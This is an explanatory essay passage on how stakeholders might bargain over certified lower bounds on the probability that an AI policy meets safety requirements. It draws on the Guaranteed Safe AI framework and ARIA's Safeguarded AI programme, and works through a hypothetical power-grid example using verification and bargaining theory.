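# Bargaining over certified lower bounds instead of true satisfaction probabilities

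## Policies, requirements, verifiers and bargaining rules

When several groups have a stake in one AI system, each may want it to meet a different safety requirement, and the best version for one group may not be the best for another. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, has rules for picking a compromise. The rules need numbers for how well each version serves each group, and an obvious candidate is the probability that the version meets the group's requirement. That probability is usually unknown, but a verification tool can often prove a lower bound on it, called a certified lower bound. The bound may be close to the true probability for one requirement and far below it for another, so groups that bargain over the bounds may reach a different compromise from the one they would have reached using the true probabilities.

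### World model, requirement, verifier

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. The paper builds such a guarantee from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. It aims to certify what is in effect a policy, the decision rule that an AI system follows.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. For a power grid, it would cover demand, weather, equipment failures and how lines and generators respond to each instruction. It only needs enough detail to express the requirements. Where the designers cannot assign probabilities to something, usually human behaviour, the model may include a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must then check all of them.

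Any guarantee holds relative to the model, which may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to allow for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably meets a specification over n steps in the model, then we should expect the policy to meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is about 0.905.

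The safety specification, or requirement, is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. It has to be something a system could in principle satisfy completely, so an open-ended score of the "more is always better" kind does not qualify. The framework permits several specifications at once, and the paper holds that collective deliberation should ideally settle the risk criteria behind them. Once the world model, a policy and a requirement are fixed, there is a satisfaction probability, written p: the true probability, in the model, that the policy meets the requirement. (If the model contains open sets of behaviours there may be several such probabilities. The example below assumes a model without them.)

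The verifier is the procedure that establishes something about p. It may return a formal proof, a bound on a probability or an asymptotic guarantee, and these differ greatly in what they establish. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. The levels up to 5 consist of ad hoc tests, standard test suites and automated searches for failures. Level 6 is probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much a finite run has left uncovered. A verifier at level 9 gives a sound bound, meaning that the true probability of failure is no higher than the value the verifier returns. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check.

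The step from an asymptotic guarantee to a sound bound matters for bargaining because an estimate that converges in the limit can still exceed p when the parties bargain, and they cannot tell from the guarantee alone whether it does. Subtracting a sound upper bound on the failure probability from 1 gives a lower bound on p that already holds when they bargain. This lower bound will often be strictly less than p, because verifiers replace what they cannot compute exactly with more pessimistic approximations.

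### Where bargaining enters

David Dalrymple, the first of those authors, also designed a research programme around the idea at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of research in the United Kingdom. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system into a power grid or a supply chain only with a checked certificate. Each certificate has the following form: for every value of some parameters θ, if condition A holds of the system at one time, then the probability that condition B holds at a later time lies in the range [l(θ), u(θ)]. If we omit the parameters, we can write this interval as [L, U]. L is the certified lower bound, and the difference p − L between the true probability p and that bound is the slack.

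The thesis uses such numbers first as a threshold. Its sample specification requires that the probability of the controller harming somebody who would have been unharmed had it done nothing stay below one in ten thousand. It also uses them in the part of the programme that Dalrymple called the sociotechnical gate. If AI systems can be made to certifiably obey arbitrary specifications, those specifications could neglect some of the people affected. The gate was therefore meant to organise deliberation about acceptable risks, to "suggest quantitative bargaining solutions that could facilitate multi-objective certifiable ML", and to use the computed guarantees in making go/no-go decisions about deployment.

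A threshold test depends only on whether the lower bound L meets the threshold, so a loose bound can at worst exclude a policy that should have passed. Bargaining depends on how large each bound is relative to the others, so one loose bound can change which policy is chosen even when all the candidates would have passed. The passage on the gate doesn't specify which point of the interval the parties should bargain with.

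A later edition of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), moved the request for bargaining solutions into a new area on sociotechnical integration. It also widened the acceptable guarantees to include estimates that are only asymptotically correct, provided that their makers add adversarial training. This makes the question harder, because some of the numbers used in bargaining might not be bounds.

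ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (October 2024), offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams. One of its open problems was which bargaining solutions or voting mechanisms "could best navigate irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances, and preferences". It suggested two approaches. The first would combine several reach-avoid specifications (get to a good state, stay out of the bad ones) into a single function that scores whole trajectories. The second would explore the Pareto frontier, the set of policies that nobody can improve on for one party without making another worse off, and find, in a reasonable number of iterations, the policy on it that implements the bargaining solution. The second approach is close to the setting studied here, where each policy in a set has a score for each requirement and a rule picks one policy.

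Conflicting requirements can also be ranked instead of bargained over. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook", a set of partially ranked rules. A higher-ranked rule takes priority over a lower one, however small the difference at stake. That seems right for "do not hit pedestrians" and "stay in lane", but it is much less attractive when each requirement belongs to a different group and no group has agreed to be ranked below another.

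Nora Ammann, the programme's new director, wrote in version 2.0 of *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that the programme had changed direction because frontier AI had advanced faster than the original thesis expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area and moved its £18 million into tools for formal modelling and verification. Applications now start with cybersecurity, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. On the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA reports £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects and says it will not go ahead with the planned second call for cyber-physical applications. The page still lists grid balancing, but only as one of several possible domains for a demonstration.

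Ammann still wants quantitative bargaining solutions after the change, and now mentions cases where information about the parties' risk attitudes and preferences is partial or uncertain. This problem is related to bargaining over certified lower bounds but distinct from it, since a stakeholder may know exactly what it wants and still have only a loose bound on how likely a policy is to deliver it. The machine-learning area that was to compute the guarantees is no longer included, although the tooling area covers certificates and the search for proofs.

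ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* site lists six grantee teams in sociotechnical integration, including one led by Markus Brill that uses social choice theory to aggregate safety preferences. Brill also co-wrote *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), which takes as given each voter's utility for every option and the threshold above which the voter approves of an option, and derives the set of options to which society consents. Before this method can be applied, one must decide what to use in place of a utility when the only number available is a bound.

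### A power grid with three controllers

The grid, controllers and figures in this small example are all hypothetical, and the arithmetic does not come from a published source.

A region wants an AI policy to balance its electricity grid. The grid operator cares about requirement 1, that the frequency of the alternating current stays within its limits. A body that represents vulnerable households cares about requirement 2, that no such household loses supply for more than an hour. Three policies are on offer. Their true satisfaction probabilities, with requirement 1 first, are

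- A: (0.96, 0.90)
- B: (0.92, 0.95)
- C: (0.90, 0.88)

Policy C is a simple rule-based controller. Both of its true scores are worse than A's and B's, so those scores give nobody a reason to want it.

The parties also need to know what happens if they fail to agree. Bargaining theory calls this outcome the disagreement point, d. Suppose the existing arrangements would continue and they meet each requirement with probability 0.80, so d = (0.80, 0.80). A stakeholder's gain from a policy is then p − d. Policy A brings gains of 0.16 and 0.10, policy B 0.12 and 0.15, and policy C 0.10 and 0.08.

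In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a report on cooperation between agents that cannot communicate, Treutlein (2023) distinguishes between setting d at a default outcome, where everybody pursues their own goals, and at a threat point, where each party picks its fallback to strengthen its bargaining position. The grid example uses a default, but a better fallback for one side can still change the result. If the existing arrangements kept the frequency within limits with a probability above 0.84, the Nash solution described below would move from B to A.

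### Four bargaining rules

The Nash solution is the policy with the largest product of gains. This favors balanced policies, because the product is close to zero if one side gains almost nothing, however much the other side gains.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution starts from the largest gain each stakeholder could get from any available policy, which here is 0.16 for the operator (from A) and 0.15 for the households (from B). It then picks the efficient policy that gives each stakeholder the same share of its largest gain. With only three policies, such a policy will rarely exist, so a natural adaptation is to pick the policy for which the smaller of the two shares is largest.

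The egalitarian rule selects the policy whose smallest gain is largest, and the utilitarian rule selects the policy with the largest total gain. All four rules select policy B when applied to the true scores.

| Rule | What it compares | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | product of gains | 0.0160 | 0.0180 | 0.0080 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | smaller share of largest possible gain | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
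| Egalitarian | smaller gain | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Utilitarian | sum of gains | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

This agreement makes the example convenient, because any rule that later picks something other than B must be reacting to the bounds.

The usual justification for maximising the product of gains is a 1950 theorem of John Nash. *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (Vazirani, 2009) states it for a set of feasible outcomes that is compact and convex and contains some outcome better than d for everybody. Under these conditions, exactly one outcome satisfies four axioms, and it is the one that maximises the product of the gains. In plain words, the axioms are as follows.

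- Pareto optimality: no other feasible outcome is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. This excludes C.
- Invariance: the solution does not depend on the units or the zero point in which each party measures its own utility.
- Symmetry: it makes no difference which party we call number 1.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options that the parties did not choose drop out, the choice stands.

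Unlike the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates the last axiom. Suppose we add a fourth policy with scores (0.99, 0.81), which is excellent for frequency and nearly useless for the households. None of the four rules would choose it, but it raises the operator's largest possible gain from 0.16 to 0.19. B now gives the operator only 63% of that, while A gives the households 67% of their largest possible gain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky choice therefore switches to A, while the other three rules stay with B. One may find this reasonable, because the operator has given up more than it seemed, or absurd, because nobody wants the new policy. Either way, a single extreme score can change the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice even when its policy is not a serious candidate.

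The invariance axiom, or scale invariance, concerns multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant. Treutlein notes that this does not change the preferences the function represents. If the operator counts each percentage point of its own requirement double, all the Nash products double too, to 0.0320, 0.0360 and 0.0160, and B still has the largest. The Kalai–Smorodinsky shares do not change, because the factor cancels. Adding a constant does not affect the gain, because the constant enters both p and d and cancels.

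The other two rules lack this property. If the operator's gains are doubled, the sums are 0.42 for A and 0.39 for B, so the utilitarian choice becomes A. If the households' gains are doubled instead, the smaller gain is 0.16 under A and 0.12 under B, so the egalitarian choice becomes A.

Satisfaction probabilities can be rescaled, even though they come with a unit of their own. If a stakeholder cares only whether its requirement holds and judges risks by expected utility, p is a legitimate utility function, but so is any positive multiple of p. A percentage point of frequency stability therefore need not matter as much as a percentage point of household supply. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules require a judgement about how much each matters. That may be a point in their favour if the parties are willing to make the judgement openly, since the Nash solution cannot take account of a claim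 that a blackout in a home with a ventilator is worse than a frequency excursion.

Ehud Kalai's generalisation has a place for such a claim. Vazirani explains that without the symmetry axiom, the solution maximises a product in which each party's gain is raised to an exponent, called the party's "clout". A clout of two has the same effect as including two identical copies of that party in the bargaining. If the operator has a clout of two, A wins with a product of 0.00256, against 0.00216 for B. If the households have that clout instead, B wins by a wider margin than before.

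Maximising a sum of gains can also leave one party worse off than it would be without a compromise. Treutlein shows that any compromise which respects unanimous preferences must maximise some weighted sum of the parties' utilities. The problem arises when the weights are fixed in advance. In his example, both parties would get 0 without a compromise, but a standard way of normalising their utilities selects an outcome worth −1 to one and 3 to the other, as does the plain sum. A rational party offered −1 would refuse. Anyone who applies the utilitarian rule to safety requirements should therefore first exclude policies that leave a stakeholder below its disagreement score, although no policy on the grid does so.

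Nash's theorem also requires a convex set, which three separate policies do not form. The standard remedy is to allow lotteries, which pick one of the policies at random. A lottery's satisfaction probability is the weighted average of its policies' satisfaction probabilities. On the grid, the four rules no longer agree once lotteries are allowed. The Nash and utilitarian rules still select B with certainty. The egalitarian rule selects a lottery that picks A with probability 1/3 and gives each side an expected gain of about 0.133. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution picks A with probability 3/7, which gives each side about 86% of its largest possible gain.

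The Nash rule still selects B, but only just. Shifting a small amount of probability from B to A raises the operator's gain and lowers the households' gain by equal proportions, so their product is unchanged to first order. Any slight change in the scores in A's favour would therefore make the rule select a lottery between A and B. A regulator might not let chance decide which controller runs a grid, and the simpler comparison considers only the three policies, without lotteries.

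## What a certified bound says and why it is loose

If a policy has a certified lower bound L of 0.90, its true probability p may be 0.90, 0.95 or 1. An upper bound U rules out the values above it, but the two bounds alone don't make any value in [L, U], including the midpoint, more likely than another. Two policies with the same L can therefore have quite different true probabilities, and a policy can have a higher p than another even though its L is lower.

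The slack p − L can arise because the verifier stopped too early, used a conservative proof method, or saw too few trials, or because the correct world model is not known exactly. All four causes can affect a single bound. Distinguishing them is useful because more computing time can greatly reduce the slack from stopping early but cannot reduce the slack from an uncertain model.

### Computation that stops early

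A Markov decision process is a world model that consists of states, actions and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three states. In state s, one action leads to a target t, to a dead end z or back to s, with probability 1/3 each. Another action leads straight to t. Suppose the requirement is to reach t, and a policy always takes the first action. The policy is equally likely to leave s for t or for z, so p = 1/2.

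Interval iteration, a standard algorithm, approaches this value from both sides. It assigns 1 to the target and 0 to the dead end, and for s it keeps a low value starting at 0 and a high value starting at 1. Each round replaces each value x for s with the average over the three possible next states, (0 + x + 1)/3. The low value goes 0, 1/3, 4/9, 13/27 and the high value goes 1, 2/3, 5/9, 14/27. The low value never exceeds p, because an average of numbers that are too low is itself too low. If the computation stops after three rounds, the certified interval is about [0.481, 0.519] and the slack is 0.019.

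More rounds shrink this slack, but the speed depends on the policy. Another policy might return to s with probability 0.999 and move to t or z with probability 0.0005 each. Its p is also 1/2, but after 100 rounds its interval is still [0.048, 0.952], and narrowing the gap to one in a million takes about 13,800 rounds, compared with 13 for the faster policy. A long horizon can loosen a bound in this way. This slack is policy-dependent, meaning that it differs between policies with the same true probability. Requirement-level slack depends only on the requirement and the value of p.

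On small models, this source of slack hardly matters. Chatterjee and colleagues asked for a relative gap of at most one in a million and allowed 15 minutes per computation. Together, an exact method, which leaves no slack, and the best variant of interval iteration solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, while those with more than 10 million usually ran out of time. A grid model reaches that size with only 24 power lines, because if each line is either working or broken, there are 2^24, or about 16.8 million, combinations.

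Rounding can also push the low value slightly above p, so that it is no longer a lower bound. Chatterjee and colleagues found that ordinary interval iteration often produced invalid results for this reason. They therefore attach a certificate that a separate program can check with exact fractions. For a lower bound, the checker applies one more averaging step and confirms that no state's value falls. That test alone isn't enough, because it would accept a value of 1 at the dead end z. Since z leads only to itself, averaging would leave its value at 1, and s could then have the value 1 as well. The certificate must therefore also contain step counts, which show that every state with a positive value has some path to the target. Lower bounds for requirements of the form "never enter a bad state" don't need step counts, so "supply returns" takes slightly more to prove than "the frequency stays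 within its limits".

The same narrowing from [0, 1] works for language models, where a requirement may concern the model's output text. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a verifier that explores the possible texts, and it includes a proof that the bounds are sound at every step, so a limited budget leaves the interval wider but still correct. The paper's simpler baseline draws complete texts from the model. If a new text meets the requirement, the baseline adds that text's probability to the lower bound. Otherwise, it subtracts the probability from the upper bound.

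The lower bound depends heavily on how the model spreads its probability. Suppose one model puts 90% of its probability on ten texts, and another spreads its probability evenly over 10,000 texts. If every text from both models meets the requirement, p is 1 for both. After checking those ten texts from the first model and any ten from the second, the verifier has a lower bound of 0.90 for the first and 0.001 for the second. Long texts make the bound looser still, because the baseline's budget is measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time.

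The baseline also stops as soon as the lower bound exceeds a given threshold or the upper bound falls to it. This is sensible for deciding whether the model passes, but it can leave the lower bound well below the true probability. With a threshold of 0.90, for example, a model with p = 0.99 may get L = 0.91 only because the verifier stopped early. Anyone who uses such bounds for bargaining should check whether they were computed for a pass/fail decision.

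### Proofs that give something away

State-by-state calculation doesn't work when the state consists of continuous quantities such as frequency and line temperature. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) instead proves a bound with a single function V of the state, called a reach-avoid supermartingale. One can think of V as a danger level. It must satisfy four conditions, in which λ is a number greater than 1.

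- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every initial state.
- V is at least λ in every unsafe state.
- From any state outside the target where V is at most λ, one step lowers V by at least a fixed amount ε > 0 on average.

If such a function exists, the policy reaches the target without entering an unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. Certifying 0.95, for example, requires λ = 20.

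The proof tracks the value of V along a run, freezing it once it reaches λ and setting it to 0 once the run reaches the target. The expected value of this stopped process never rises, so it stays at most 1. Let q be the probability that the process has reached λ by a given time. Those runs contribute at least λq to the expected value at that time, and the others contribute at least 0 because V is never negative. Hence λq ≤ 1, so q ≤ 1/λ, which is known as Ville's inequality. A run cannot become unsafe without V reaching λ, so the probability of an unsafe run is also at most 1/λ. Runs in which V never reaches λ must reach the target, because the fixed decrease ε prevents them from continuing forever without doing so.

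The bound can be loose wherever this argument uses an inequality. V may jump far beyond λ instead of just reaching it. A run that reaches λ counts as a failure in the proof, even if it recovers without ever becoming unsafe. The expected value falls at every step, but the proof uses only that it does not exceed 1.

A made-up random walk shows how much slack this can leave. The state is a whole number from 0 to 10, where 0 is the target and 10 is unsafe. The walk starts at 1, and each step goes up with probability 0.4 and down with probability 0.6. The textbook formula for such walks gives p ≈ 0.991. Let V be the state itself, so V is 1 at the start and 10 in the unsafe state. V falls by 0.2 per step on average, so it meets the conditions with λ = 10 and certifies a lower bound of 0.90. The slack is 0.091, even though the model is exact and the computation is finished.

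A better function removes it. V(x) = 2(1.5^x − 1) is also 1 at the start, but it is about 113 in the unsafe state, and its average stays constant from step to step. This gives a bound of 0.991, the true value. (Meeting the condition of a strict decrease requires a slightly flatter function and costs as little as one likes.)

A better proof may tighten the bound even with the same function. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, proved that a reach-avoid supermartingale supports a strictly tighter bound than the one from the year before. In the walk, V is at most 10, so an average fall of 0.2 is a fall of at least 2%. The walk needs at least nine steps to get from 1 to 10, so the bound on the probability of failure is multiplied by 0.98^9 and drops from 0.100 to 0.083. The certified lower bound therefore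 rises from 0.900 to 0.917 with the same policy and model.

They wanted the tighter bound because they chain several policies together, and small losses compound. Suppose a requirement takes five stages, each like the random walk, and each guarantee holds wherever the previous stage ends. The true probability of completing all five is about 0.96. Multiplying the five bounds gives 0.59 if each is 0.90, and 0.65 if each is 0.917. A requirement with many stages can have a very loose bound even if the bound for each stage looks reasonable.

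In their experiments the policy and V are neural networks, and the verifier cannot check that V decreases at infinitely many states, so it checks a stricter condition at the points of a grid. If the grid spacing is τ and K limits how steeply the relevant functions can change, V must fall by more than τK at each grid point, which guarantees that it also falls between them. K depends on the networks' Lipschitz constants, which are upper limits on their steepness. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) explain in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* that finding the smallest valid constant is intractable, so verifiers use larger ones. For a small network in their paper, the usual method gives 10 and their own method gives 4, which in this case is the true value. A verifier that uses 10 may reject a valid V.

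Higher probabilities are harder to certify. To certify a probability ρ, V must rise from at most 1 in the initial states to at least 1/(1 − ρ) in the unsafe states. If these two sets of states are a distance D apart, V needs a steepness of at least 9/D for ρ = 0.9, 99/D for ρ = 0.99 and 999,999/D for ρ = 0.999999. A steeper function generally needs a finer grid, and making a grid ten times finer multiplies the number of points by 100 in two dimensions and by 10,000 in four.

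Badings and colleagues take the logarithm of the conditions. The minimum steepness then grows only with ln(1/(1 − ρ)), from about 2.3/D for ρ = 0.9 to 13.8/D for ρ = 0.999999. In one of their examples, with ρ = 0.9999, the new condition permits a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension.

### Bounds from a limited number of trials

A verifier can also run the policy many times in simulation and count the failures, which researchers call statistical model checking. If each trial succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n trials succeed is p^n. When all n do succeed, the 95% lower bound on p is the value at which that chance is 5%, which is 0.05^(1/n). This is 0.741 for 10 trials, 0.9705 for 100 and 0.9970 for 1,000. For large n it is close to 1 − 3/n.

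A policy that passes every trial therefore gets a higher certified bound on requirements whose trials are quicker to run, because more of them can be run. In the grid example, a simulated trial of the frequency requirement might take a few minutes, while a trial of the household requirement might have to cover a whole winter of storms, faults and repairs. If there is time for 1,000 frequency trials and 100 household trials, and the policy passes all of them, the lower bounds are 0.9970 and 0.9705. The difference of 0.0265 results from how long each trial takes and is not evidence that the policy meets the frequency requirement more reliably.

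The bound also depends on the statistical method. Hoeffding's inequality, another valid way to get a 95% lower bound, gives only 0.878 for 100 trials without a failure and 0.961 for 1,000. With no failures, the textbook normal approximation returns an unjustified lower bound of 1, because it estimates uncertainty from the observed variation and there is none. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) surveyed the available tools in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* and found that many use unsound methods, whose results are wrong more often than their stated error rates. If one stakeholder's bound comes from an unsound tool and another's from a sound one, the comparison favours the first stakeholder.

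Requirements about an average amount, such as the expected hours of lost supply, need more care because one extreme run can dominate the average. Budde and colleagues bound the amount a run can produce, then recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error in the whole estimated distribution of outcomes.

Even a sound statistical bound is weaker than a proof, since it may exceed p in up to 5% of cases. With three policies and two requirements, there are six bounds, and the chance that at least one is too high may be as large as 30%. Parties who want 95% confidence in all six can divide the permitted error for each bound by six. This correction, too, lowers the bound more when there are fewer trials. For a record with no failures, the bound falls from 0.9970 to 0.9952 with 1,000 trials, and from 0.9705 to 0.9532 with 100.

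Certifying that failures are very rare takes many trials. Establishing p ≥ 0.999999 with 95% confidence takes about three million trials without a failure, because a policy whose p is exactly 0.999999 would pass them all only 5% of the time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a car drives a million miles without needing intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. If failures occur at a constant rate, the confidence in that claim is 63%, so "probably" is about right. The 95% upper bound is three failures per million miles.

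Sampling does not work for some requirements. If a run may go on forever, a run in which supply has not yet returned cannot yet be counted as a success or a failure. Žikelić and colleagues note that statistical methods usually fail when only an infinite run can reveal a violation. One can set a deadline, but this changes the requirement.

### Uncertainty about the world model

All these bounds are relative to a world model, which may be wrong. One remedy is to certify only what holds in every model in a set. If the set contains the correct model, the worst case over the set is still a lower bound on p, though usually a loose one.

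In the three-state example, suppose engineers know only that the one-step chances of moving from s to the target and from s to the dead end each lie between 0.30 and 0.36. The probability of eventually reaching the target is lowest when these chances are 0.30 and 0.36 respectively, which gives 0.30/0.66, or 0.455. If both are really 1/3, p is 0.5 and the slack is 0.045. Interval iteration on the worst case converges to 0.455, and further computation will not raise it. Better measurements will, but halving a statistical margin of error generally takes about four times as many observations.

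Part of the loss may still come from the proof. Suppose a policy succeeds if the first day is windy and the second is calm, and the daily chance of wind is an unknown number θ between 0.4 and 0.6, the same on both days. The probability of success is θ(1 − θ), which is never below 0.24. A verifier that takes the worst θ for each day separately multiplies a 0.4 chance of wind by a 0.4 chance of calm and certifies only 0.16. A verifier that uses the same θ for both days can certify 0.24.

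Human behaviour is the usual reason for such a set. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both highly accurate and interpretable, and accept that a system may combine strong models of machinery with weaker models of the people around it. A requirement that depends on people therefore tends to get a looser bound than one that depends on physics.

For example, suppose that a controller protects vulnerable households with probability 0.95 under ordinary demand, but with probability 0.70 if everyone in the region charges a car in the same hour. If the designers include that behaviour in the set and assign no probability to it, the lower bound is 0.70 at most, however unlikely such an hour may be. If they leave it out, the bound can rise to 0.95, but it no longer covers a day on which people do charge their cars together. A tighter bound is therefore not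 always a better one. (Whether a stakeholder should care about the worst case to this extent is a separate question, about preferences.)

Allowing for errors that lie outside the whole set also affects requirements unequally, because the loss grows with the number of steps. With the factor (1 − ε)^n from the previous section and ε = 0.0001, a lower bound of 1 falls by almost 0.1 over 1,000 steps but by only 0.001 over ten.

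### How tightness differs between requirements and policies

Experiments with supermartingales give some idea of how uneven the bounds can be in practice. The table shows the largest probability that each method certified on four control tasks. The older certificate, which Žikelić and colleagues used for comparison, first proves that the policy reaches the target and then addresses safety. The baseline is the Badings group's own implementation of the 2022 method.

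| Task | Older certificate (Žikelić and colleagues) | Reach-avoid supermartingale (Žikelić and colleagues) | Baseline (Badings and colleagues) | Logarithmic certificate (Badings and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| Linear system, harder layout | not tested | not tested | below 80% | 99.9999% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% | 80% | 99.9999% |
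| Collision avoidance | none | 90.4% | 80% | 99.9999% |

The two pairs of columns are not directly comparable. The 2022 experiments allowed three hours per run, but Badings and colleagues allowed 30 minutes, tried only a few fixed probabilities between 80% and 99.9999%, and required success in at least eight of ten runs. All these methods also adjust the policy while searching for a certificate, so different cells may describe different policies, and a low figure can mean a loose bound, a worse policy or both.

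Even so, the last two columns show that the logarithmic method found policies with a true probability of at least 0.999999 for every task in the table. Under the same time limit, the baseline certified 0.999 for the linear system and only 0.8 for the pendulum. Since excellent policies exist for both, most of this difference probably comes from the proof. If one stakeholder cared about the linear system and another about the pendulum, their scores would differ by about 0.2 at the start of bargaining, and little of that gap would reflect how well each could be served.

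The linear system with a harder layout is the most telling case, because mainly the requirement has changed, yet the baseline drops from 0.999 to failing even at 0.8. Stakeholders probably could not anticipate this from the wording of their requirements.

Larger state spaces make certification harder for the better method too. With three dimensions, it certified bounds of 0.999999 for one task and 0.9999 for a robot moving in a plane. In preliminary tests with four dimensions, Badings and colleagues reached 0.9999 within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs. Describing a regional power grid would take many more than four dimensions.

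Certification also depends on the policy. The same group started from policies trained with several standard algorithms and tried to certify a bound of 0.999999. With one choice of settings, certification took a little over three minutes on average for pendulum policies that one algorithm had trained for 10,000 steps. After a million steps of the same training, it no longer succeeded reliably with those settings, although it did with others. The group suspects that longer training may fit a policy too closely to its reward. If so, a policy that does its job better can be harder to certify, and comparing policies by their bounds could be misleading.

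For the grid, this suggests that the household requirement will usually have the looser bound, because that requirement depends on demand, storms and repair crews, and each trial is long. The frequency requirement depends mostly on well-understood physics. But a long time span can reverse this. Suppose a verifier proves that the frequency is outside its limits in any given second with probability at most one in a billion. Adding up these probabilities gives a lower bound of 0.9994 on the probability of a week without a violation, but only 0.68 for ten years. The true probability over ten years may be much higher, since one disturbance can last many seconds and the sum counts each second separately.

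## Whether a lower bound can stand in for a utility

Stakeholders who know that their bounds are unevenly loose may still want to bargain over them. Their argument would have three premises. A stakeholder should get credit only for what someone has proven. What the verifier has proven about a policy is L. And a bargaining rule accepts any numerical payoff, so L can replace p in the formulas for the four rules. All three sound reasonable, but none of them holds without qualification. (The examples with two world models below are hypothetical, and their arithmetic does not come from a published source.)

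### What a bargaining rule needs from its numbers

One can put any numbers into the formulas, but the case for the Nash solution assumes that they are utilities and that each party judges lotteries by expected utility. A coin toss between two outcomes is then worth the average of their utilities. Bastianello and LiCalzi (2019) remark in *The Probability to Reach an Agreement as a Foundation for Axiomatic Bargaining* that Nash did not justify the expected utility assumption.

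A lottery over policies should have a utility equal to the weighted average of the policies' utilities. True satisfaction probabilities meet this condition, but a lower bound L taken as the worst case over several world models does not. Suppose engineers cannot tell which of two models is correct. Policy X meets a requirement with probability 0.9 under model 1 and 0.5 under model 2, and policy Y meets it with probability 0.5 under model 1 and 0.9 under model 2. Each policy has L = 0.5. But a coin toss between them meets the requirement with probability 0.7 under either model, so the lottery has L = 0.7 rather than the average, 0.5.

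The lottery does better because X and Y have different worst models. In general, the worst case of an average is at least the average of the worst cases, so averaging the bounds of two policies gives a valid but possibly loose bound for the lottery. If the parties compute each lottery's bound directly, the set of certified scores, together with all lower scores, is still convex, and the Nash product still has a unique maximum. They would make a mistake if they verified only the individual policies and interpolated linearly between their bounds.

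### Caution as a preference

A stakeholder could reasonably prefer the coin toss to X and to Y. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) developed the standard theory of such preferences in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. They study acts, which assign a lottery over outcomes to each possible state of nature. Here the acts are policies, and the unknown state is which model is correct.

Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, somebody who prefers f to g must also prefer the mixture containing f when both are mixed with the same third act in the same proportion. Someone who ranks policies by L violates this axiom. They are indifferent between X and Y, but if we mix each of them half and half with Y, the first mixture has L = 0.7 and the second is just Y, with L = 0.5.

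Gilboa and Schmeidler keep the axiom only for mixtures with a constant act, which cannot serve as a hedge because it offers the same prospects in every state. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. They also assume some standard conditions (the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall). A person's ranking meets all these requirements exactly when the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some set of probability distributions, given some utility function. This rule is called maxmin expected utility.

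For a stakeholder who cares only whether its requirement holds, the lowest expected utility is the satisfaction probability in the worst model. This probability equals L if the verifier computes the worst case exactly. So for some possible stakeholders, the correct payoff would be L rather than p, even if p were known.

Such stakeholders can also use the Nash product. Bastianello and LiCalzi review a version of the Nash solution that Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson introduced in 1992 for people who do not follow expected utility. A party can object to an agreement if it would rather hold out for some alternative, at a given risk that the talks break down, than accept the agreement. The agreement qualifies if, for every such objection, the other party likes holding out for the agreement at the same risk at least as much as accepting the alternative. Grant and Kajii showed in 1995 that these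 agreements maximize the product of the parties' values, provided that each party's value for a gamble between an outcome and breakdown is proportional to the chance of getting the outcome.

Certified gains meet that condition if the disagreement score is the same under every model. With L = 0.9 and d = 0.8, an even chance of agreement has a worst case of 0.85, which is d plus half the gain. If the disagreement score also depends on the model, the condition can fail. Suppose agreement brings policy X and breakdown brings policy Y. A maxmin stakeholder would then prefer a coin toss between agreement and breakdown to either of them, and L − d would no longer measure what it stands to gain.

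But even a cautious stakeholder need not want L. The set of distributions in maxmin expected utility describes how somebody chooses, and it need not coincide with the set of models that the engineers could not rule out. Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, separate the two. In their theory the decision maker receives an objective set of distributions and then selects a set to be cautious about, which may be smaller. In the most specific version, the value of an act is

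ε × (its worst case over the whole set) + (1 − ε) × (its value at the centre of the set),

where ε measures the dislike of imprecise information. With ε = 0 this is expected utility, and with ε = 1 it is the worst case over everything.

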